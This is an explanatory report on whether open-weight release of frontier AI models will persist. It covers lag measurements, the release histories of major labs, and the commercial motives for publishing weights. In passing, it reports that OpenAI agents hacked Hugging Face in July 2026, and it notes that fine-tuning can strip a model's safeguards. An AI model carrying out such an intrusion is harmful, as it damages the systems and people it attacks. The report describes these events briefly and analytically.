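# Whether Open-Weight Release of Frontier AI Models Will Persist

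## What is open-weight release, and how close to the frontier is it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Some of the most capable language models are open-weight. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and on 1 December Amazon did the same with its model Ergo. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models lead most rankings, sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret.

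A company can publish one model's weights and withhold the next's, so people disagree about whether open-weight release will last near the frontier (the capability level of the best models publicly available at a given time).

### What the weights are and what they allow

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Software turns the text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights through many layers. The weights are numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training, over trillions of words, until the predictions are good. The result is a fixed file that contains everything the model has learned. Programs that run such files are widely available, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

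The file can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at any one step, according to *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Running it takes specialised servers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many, but smaller models are less capable. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that ran on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that ran on one graphics chip scored twenty-three points below it.

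Users of a closed model don't receive the file. They send requests through an app or an API, a paid connection to someone else's computers, and get answers back. The company can therefore monitor requests and intervene. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down.

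Someone with the weights avoids all of that. They can run the model on their own machines and keep confidential data there. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might do this to teach a model its own record format. Attackers can also use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, which researchers have found surprisingly easy. The lack of filters can help defenders too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because questions about it set off the closed models' security filters.

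Users without the hardware can buy access from a host, a company that runs a published model, often one it did not train. Artificial Analysis tracked 19 sellers of Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks of its publication, and 29 sellers of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can use the same model through another, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it.

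Publication is also irreversible. As Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, a developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it, so there is no "kill switch". The developer can delete its own copy from a public site, but other copies will still work. A company worried about misuse therefore has to decide before release whether to publish the model. If every developer stopped publishing, existing open-weight models would remain in circulation but fall further behind the frontier with each new closed release.

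### Open weights, open source and licences

People often call these models "open source", but most are less open than the term implies. Open-source software comes with the material needed to rebuild and change it, which for a language model would include its training code and an account of its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Mozilla also describes a more open release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Artificial Analysis's Openness Index gives up to 6 points for a model's availability and licence, and separately up to 12 for disclosure of how the developer made it.

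Open-weight models are harder for outsiders to continue than open-source programs, which volunteers can keep developing from the source code after a company abandons them. If a company stops publishing weights, outsiders can adapt its last published model, but they lack the data, methods and large amount of computing power needed to make the next one.

A developer can let anyone download a model but still forbid certain uses in its licence. The research group Epoch AI labels Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, as open weights with restricted use. It labels Kimi K2.5, published two months later, as "unrestricted". All three are open-weight in the sense used here, because anyone can download them.

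### Three claims that can be checked

"Will open release persist?" is too loose to answer, because people on both sides of the dispute have different things in mind. It contains at least these claims:

1. Some developers will go on publishing the weights of capable models.
2. The best published model will stay within about six months of the frontier.
3. At least one leading lab will publish its best model.

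Developers could keep releasing open weights without releasing anything near the frontier, for example by publishing only small models for phones and laptops. Even if every leading company stopped releasing weights, a government-funded laboratory might keep published models within six months of the frontier.

As of December 2026, the first claim is clearly true. The November list from Artificial Analysis includes models from twelve developers, among them Tencent, Xiaomi, Nvidia and the French company Mistral. The claim about leading labs depends on whether Moonshot counts as one, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not meet the criterion. Moonshot's newest flagship came close to theirs on some rankings and fell well short on others.

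Companies can also limit open-weight release considerably without ending it, and the mildest way is to delay the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Its successor reached API customers on 23 October with a promise of weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Until the weights are published, Moonshot decides who may sell the model. Twelve days is a short delay, but a company that found it profitable could extend it to six months and still call itself open.

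A developer can also publish a lesser model and keep its best one closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. On Epoch AI's capability scale, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. A developer can also tighten the licence, for instance by barring large competitors from selling the model, or withhold permission or downloads from users in certain countries. Licence terms and regional limits constrain established companies much more than individuals, who can copy the file from someone else.

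The last form is a promise to release weights that the developer does not keep. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September had a separate category for these models, "weights promised, not shipped". On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Kimi K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model, eight days before anyone outside Moonshot could download it. Moonshot did release the weights, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the files were on Hugging Face. Still, a model should be counted as open-weight from the day its weights can be downloaded rather than the day it is announced.

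### Measuring the lag

The usual measure of closeness is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag for an open model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December, gives the most recent calculation of this kind. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which estimates models' general ability from many tests and places models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. No better open model had come out by 3 December, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Amazon's Ergo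 scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. For the other flagship releases that Raschka names, going back to 2024, the lag at launch ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

So the six-month claim holds on this index, with about three months to spare, but the result depends heavily on one company, Moonshot. Without it, the best published model would be Ergo, which meets the six-month limit by less than a week.

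A lag measured in days also doesn't show how far ahead the frontier is in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, 31 above Kimi. In June yaroslavvb made the same observation about GLM-5.2. Its index score of 51 matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. If closed labs make a sudden jump, the measured lag doesn't change until an open model catches up with it.

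Epoch AI's own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a similar result. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Its estimate the previous October was about three months. In September, Mozilla repeated the four-month average and put the gap between the leaders on September 1 at five points. These averages look more certain than the scores behind them. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April, a score of 151.6 with a margin of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The closed frontier has moved since then. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing the top spot.

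Rankings fluctuate more than lags do. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests meant to resemble real work, were closed and the next four were open. In mid-October, MIT Technology Review reported that the top eight were closed. Ten days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and took second place. A few open or closed releases can reorder the ranking, so a ranking from a single day is weak evidence for anything lasting.

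Task length is a more tangible measure of the gap. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and found that the leading closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open models could. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, and at that pace the open models were 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months behind. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and, as an advocate of open software, has a stake in the result, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

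The longest general estimate of the lag comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on its own tests in five domains and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Part of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate of four months may come from the choice of models, since CAISI judged one DeepSeek release while Epoch AI averaged over the best open models of several months. Narrower tests also give lags longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

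### Why the measured gap can mislead

Most doubts about these numbers concern the tests. Developers can train models on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, or on very similar tasks. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, their models will look closer to the frontier on public tests than they are.

On Artificial Analysis's old index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. In October, four days after Willison reported those figures, the firm switched to a new version in which tests with private questions or held-out answers carry 60% of the weight, and the gap between the two models grew from 3 points to 12. The best models with weights already public scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's lesser models.

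This may mean less than it appears to, because the new version also dropped three tests and brought in different subjects. On Terminal-Bench-Science, an added test of scientific research tasks done on a computer, Kimi scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon classes that test as public, so secret questions cannot explain the shortfall, and Kimi seems to be weaker at the tasks themselves. Yet Kimi led every model the firm measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and computer use. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to single-number gaps because they hide which capabilities the open models cover.

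Amazon (2026) found the same split when it launched Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon wrote this internal test and sells Ergo, so Ergo's lead over Kimi deserves some suspicion. Its deficit against Opus 5.5 is easier to believe because it makes the product look worse. On Amazon's hardest internal set, made up of very long tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Ergo 20.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 7.3, so Ergo was well ahead of the closed models of the spring but far behind those of the winter.

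Some errors make open models look further behind than they are. Evaluators often test open models through hosts, whose software can introduce faults that lower the score. Top scores for closed models also tend to come from their most expensive settings. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 cost a tenth as much, but its score on the new index fell from 58 to 35, below Kimi's 46. Accounting for price does not close the gap entirely, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 a task. But the gap may not matter for much ordinary work. Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so Mozilla draws the lines too sharply when it argues from the task-length data that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve. Still, a user with one-hour tasks has little reason to pay for a frontier model.

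Models with similar lags can also differ in usefulness. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) contend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement in January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

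All these measures count the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap between private and downloadable models larger than the measured lag. For example, Epoch AI's records show that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for as long before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag on 3 December would become about seven months.

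## Which Western labs have published weights, and why did some stop?

OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Mistral have all published the weights of some models and withheld others. Anthropic has never released the weights of its Claude models. The case against counting on open release starts from this history. No company has committed itself to publishing, so each decides model by model and publishes when it would lose little by doing so. A lab that trails its rivals, or makes its money elsewhere, loses few sales by giving a model away and gains users and goodwill. But once its models are good enough to sell, publishing them means giving the product to competitors. If this is right, openness depends on a lab's commercial position, and today's publishers will stop as they catch up.

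The argument is too easy to confirm when stated this loosely, because almost any decision can look self-interested afterwards. A sharper version predicts that labs will stop publishing their best models when they start selling access to them, and that whatever they still publish will compete little with what they sell. A rival explanation is that labs stop because their models have become too dangerous to release. A lab's most capable model is usually both its most valuable and its most dangerous, so both explanations often predict the same decision. The timing of each lab's decision and the reasons it gave help to distinguish the two explanations.

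### OpenAI

OpenAI first withheld a model's weights in February 2019, before it had a model to sell. It announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It said it was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two computer science graduates had published a replica. The danger explanation fits this case well, because OpenAI watched for misuse and published the full model once withholding it achieved little.

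In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, only through an API. The first reason it gave for not publishing the weights was that selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research". It added that the API let it respond to misuse, and that few people could run so large a model. The last reason is weak, since a host could have run GPT-3 for them. OpenAI's commercial position had also changed since GPT-2. It had set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and taken a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft that July. In September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

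When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept even the model's size secret, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge "we were wrong" about the company's earlier openness. He expected AI to become so powerful that publishing it would make no sense. But only six months before, OpenAI had published Whisper, a useful speech recognition model that did not compete with GPT-4. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 36 cases in which a government-backed language model project outside the United States and China disclosed which existing model it had built on, and in 3 of them that model was Whisper.

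OpenAI's return to open language models followed the release of R1 by its Chinese competitor DeepSeek in January 2025. Eleven days after that release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not a top priority. In July, OpenAI postponed its promised open model to run more safety tests, and Altman warned that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". It published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August, after testing what attackers might do with them. Altman said he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States". In October 2025, OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, fine-tuned versions that sort content according to a written policy.

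OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss, after more than five years without an important new open language model. Two days later, it released GPT-5 as a closed model. This closely fits the commercial prediction, because OpenAI gave away a model that could win over developers who wanted to run their own and sold access to the better one.

### Meta

Meta has changed course more often. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, under a non-commercial licence meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. In July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial use. Fortune (2023) noted that the licence required organisations with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other large language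 models. Meta's largest competitors were the most likely to be affected by either restriction.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out his full case for open models in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the same day as Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. He expected open models to become the industry standard, as the Linux operating system had. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform as it had depended on Apple's phones, and he argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama did not cut into Meta's revenue the way publishing its own models would have cut into OpenAI's. Industry analysts cited by the Columbia Journalism Review said that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no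 cloud service through which to sell AI and needed partners to host Llama.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He added that Meta would hold back a model if a change in its abilities made releasing it irresponsible. Meta's openness thus depended on two conditions that Zuckerberg had stated in public, one about revenue and one about danger.

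Both conditions soon came under strain. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but they were poorly received and, as Siegler notes, the largest model, Behemoth, was never released. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) suggested that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open releases. A Meta spokesperson denied any change, saying that the company had never released everything and expected to keep training both open and closed models.

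On 8 April 2026, Meta unveiled Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division under Alexandr Wang. Meta withheld the weights, which it had released for its earlier models, but hoped to open future versions, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Wang publicly cited safety. Consensus Drift quotes him as saying that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta applied safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Wang later told Bloomberg that the warning signs had appeared early in training, "particularly around bio risk", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

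That is a coherent reason to sell access and withhold weights, since Meta can filter requests only on its own servers, but it was not the only reason. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to open versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to check for added safety risks and to keep some pieces proprietary. Wang's public explanation covered only the safety risks.

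Four months later Meta reversed again. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, training the small model on the outputs of Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026) described in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* as Meta's most advanced model on the market. According to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier.

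Mozilla's September report says that a "major US lab" had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks. The lab is almost certainly Meta, because the date fits and OpenAI had returned a year earlier. When Mozilla wrote this, Meta's return consisted only of a laptop model and a promise.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October by publishing the weights as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, and it can run on two high-end desktop computers.

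But by the time Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it had sold the model for 71 days and released better ones. On 2 September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would ever open the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, three days before Muse Spark Open, it introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it offers through an API and a coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Siegler had described this approach in advance, with a model released closed and opened later.

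Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open releases as a matter of principle in *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer. He called a "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes his more modest promise that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Zuckerberg also wanted American open models to beat the Chinese ones, and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers instead of restricting foreign models. Nolan suggests more self-interested motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness could set the company apart, reassure investors and win political support.

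A simple commercial theory does not easily explain Meta's reopening. By October the company was selling access to models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 explanation of why openness cost it nothing no longer applied. It still published a large model, but protected itself in the licence. Muse Glimmer is free for nearly any use, while Muse Spark Open comes with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it without paying, which implies that others need an agreement with Meta.

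The safety explanation is also incomplete. In April Wang called Muse Spark unsuitable for publication. In October Meta said that its successor had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's own framework, and it released the weights before the full evaluation report. Outsiders can't tell from Meta's statements alone whether it solved the problem in those six months or became more willing to accept the risk.

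### Google, xAI and Mistral

Google released the weights of some of the best language models of their day when it wasn't yet selling such models. It released BERT in late 2018 and T5, with up to 11 billion weights, a year later. It then stopped releasing the weights of its strongest models. It announced PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, in April 2022 and kept it to itself for almost a year before offering paid access. That delay is slight evidence against the commercial theory, because Google wasn't yet selling the model, though it may have expected to. Commercial motives were plainer by February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Washington Post reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to share research papers only after the company had turned the work into products.

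Of the five companies, Google comes closest to a stable policy. Since February 2024 it has sold access to Gemini and published the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models "built from the same research and technology used to create the Gemini models". Google said at the launch that it wanted to make AI helpful for everyone. The largest Gemma had 7 billion weights at first, 27 billion by June 2024, still 27 billion in March 2025, and 31 billion in April 2026. Google has improved each generation while keeping it small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card, so customers who want its best model still have to pay for Gemini.

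Google has made Gemma's licence terms more generous. Intelligibberish (2026), a technology blog, reports that Gemma 4 uses the Apache 2.0 licence without extra clauses, although Epoch AI lists the model as restricted. The blog takes this as a sign that competition in openness makes it harder for any lab to stop publishing weights. That may be true of small models, but Gemma has put no visible pressure on Google to publish Gemini.

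xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, including its commitment to openness. Keeping his own model closed would have been embarrassing. Grok-1 had 314 billion weights and was the company's current model, but xAI announced Grok-1.5 only eleven days later and did not publish it alongside.

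Musk then decided that xAI would open each model once the next one was fully out. When he launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he expected to release Grok 2 within a few months. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of 2024, in August, when it was already selling Grok 4. The licence forbade using the model to train other models. Under a rule like this, a company can keep releasing weights indefinitely without releasing any near the frontier, because it decides when a successor counts as "fully out".

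Mistral, a French start-up, has the most mixed record. It published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and argued that open development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias in AI. In December it published a larger model, Mixtral, but sold a better one, Mistral Medium, only through its API. In February 2024 it launched its flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde that sales would pay for research and that Mistral would keep offering both open and commercial models.

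Five months later, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and other non-commercial use. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025 but hinted that it would open a large model within weeks. Almost seven months later, in December 2025, it released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. Mistral Small 4 followed in March 2026 on the same terms, according to US Content Hub. Mistral is therefore an imperfect example for the contingency argument, because it did not steadily retreat from open weights.

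Mistral has a commercial reason to publish its weights that OpenAI lacks. Many of its customers are European companies and public bodies that want to run AI on their own machines, and it can charge them for help. Governments in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have backed national models built at least partly on its weights. That advantage may be fading. Consensus Drift found no new government-backed projects that announced they were building on Mistral between February and the end of 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen gained one every quarter.

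### How well the contingency argument fits

The commercial prediction holds up well for flagships. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have each sold their newest and best model while publishing a smaller or older one. The clearest exceptions are Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-1 and Mistral Large 3, all from companies that were trailing the leaders. Since 2020, none of these five companies has published a language model that led the field, though Llama 3.1 405B trailed by only 71 days.

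The argument is much weaker as a forecast that labs will close for good, because OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all withheld important models and later published again. If a company's openness depends on its circumstances, a lab that falls behind has reason to reopen. Chinese competition seems to have been one reason OpenAI and Meta did so. Altman's change of tone came days after R1, and Zuckerberg named foreign open models as the rivals to beat. The American releases are therefore less of an independent safeguard than they look, since OpenAI and Meta would lose one of their reasons to publish if Chinese companies stopped.

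Safety concerns explain some decisions better than money does, especially the decision about GPT-2. Their role in later decisions is harder to judge, because the companies' views on safety have tended to suit their business at the time. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openness made AI safer, in 2025 that it called for care, and in 2026 that spreading power was the foundation of safety. He could have believed each of these, since the models became far more capable over those two years. Still, a company's stated principles have been a poor guide to its next release. Whether it was ahead or behind and what it had to sell have been better guides, though the sample is only five companies, and they watch one another closely.

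The table pairs a major published model from each lab with one it kept closed at about the same time. The last column is an inference from each company's position.

| Lab | Published | Kept closed | Changes of course | Stated reasons | Likely commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed with GPT-3, June 2020; partly reopened August 2025 | Closing: revenue, misuse, cost of running the model. Reopening: an American open stack | Sell the best model; win developers who might choose DeepSeek |
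| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Wonder Full (October 2026) | Opened July 2023; closed April 2026; partly reopened August 2026 | Closing: biological and other risks. Reopening: balance of power, competition with China | Began selling access; needed to stand out after weaker models |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Gemini flagships | Withheld PaLM, April 2022; launched Gemma, February 2024 | Gemma: making AI helpful for everyone | Attract developers without giving away Gemini |
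| xAI | Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Opened March 2024; older models only from 2025 | Open each model once its successor is fully out | Goodwill from models it no longer needs to sell |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | Closed its flagship February 2024; limited release July 2024; fully open December 2025 | Closing: sales pay for research. Opening: fighting censorship and bias | Sell to customers who want to run models themselves |

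## What does a company gain and lose by publishing weights?

A company that publishes a model can still sell access to it, but so can anyone else with enough chips, and those sellers did not pay for the training. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all published models anyway in 2026. Developers do this partly because of what else they sell and partly because they would have earned little by keeping the model to themselves.

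### What publishing can earn

*Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), by the programmer Joel Spolsky, is the best-known account of why companies pay to develop software and then give it away. The argument concerns complements, which are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a company gains if the complements of its own product cost as little as possible. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell software for web servers. IBM spent millions on open-source business software because it was turning into a consulting company, and customers who spent less on software had more to spend on consultants.

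Every copy of an AI model needs chips, so chip makers gain when models are free. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, adapted its products to run GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. Its revenue rose 108% to about 6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Cambricon benefited from these models without paying to train any of them. That gives a chip maker a reason to welcome open models but a weaker reason to pay for one, although Nvidia does publish its own.

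Publishing weights can also help a company sell cloud computing, since someone who downloads Alibaba's Qwen models for free may still rent Alibaba's computers to run them. *China's AI firms scaled up on open source models* reports that Alibaba has about 36% of China's cloud market and that cloud revenue has been its main source of growth since 2024, the year after it began publishing Qwen. The timing is weak evidence that Qwen caused the growth, because AI raised demand for cloud computing everywhere in those years. Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and of the flagships that followed, according to AI Central, so for a time even a company with a very large cloud business judged its best models too valuable to give away.

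Advertising is a less direct complement. Google gave away the Android phone system, which helped keep people on its search engine. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying he did not expect Llama to bring in "a large amount of revenue in the near term" but wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product. Meta earns its money from ads in those products, so better AI helps it even when competitors have the same AI.

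Spolsky also described how the strategy fails. Sun Microsystems sold computers and promoted free software to go with them, but its Java language let programs run on anyone's computer, which made Sun's hardware easier to replace. A cloud company that publishes weights runs a similar risk, because the model works just as well on a competitor's cloud. In February 2026 Amazon began selling access to six open models trained by DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Alibaba, which runs a competing cloud, had paid to train one of them.

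Free models also spread faster. Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and outsiders have made over 300,000 modified versions, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. But downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 modified versions, about half as many. Even so, the models have spread widely, and that is worth money if programmers who learn one family of models stay with it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes the hope that once other companies standardise on a developer's models, the developer can more easily bring their innovations into its own products.

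Z.ai makes a related case to its shareholders in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It argues that wide distribution is a "prerequisite for the model to receive real-world task feedback", so open source is not a cost. But people who run GLM on their own machines need not send Z.ai anything, so the feedback comes mainly from those who try the free model and then use Z.ai's service. Outside research is a more dependable benefit. Habibi found that researchers who work on language models did significantly more research-related work after Meta released LLaMA, and Meta could use what they published.

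Publishing weights may also help a company hire. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that programmers contribute to free software partly because potential employers can see their work. An AI researcher at a lab that publishes has the same advantage over one whose work stays secret. This is plausible, but a lab can also let its researchers publish papers without releasing weights, and the salaries at closed labs attract researchers to them instead.

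The evidence on fundraising is better, though hard to interpret. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, passed $100 million about a month after it published Kimi K2.5. Stanciuc's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (2026) reports that this figure reached $300 million in June and that a new funding round valued the company at over $30 billion. By September the valuation was $50 billion, compared with about $74 billion for DeepSeek and $66 billion for Z.ai, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Open releases let an unknown company prove quickly that its model is good. But investors may be paying for the quality and the sales growth,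 which a closed model could also have had. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted far more money than any of the open developers.

A published model can also force competitors to charge less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, found that closed developers made measurable cuts after each major open release. The same study measured a 600-fold fall in prices overall, so some of those cuts would probably have come anyway. Cheaper AI directly saves money for a company like Meta, which mostly uses models in its own products. A company that sells models also faces the lower prices, so it gains only if they hurt its rivals more. DeepSeek's prices had that effect in the summer of 2026, when they raised doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares, according to Rai (2026), in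 *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's other competitors all shared the benefit without publishing anything.

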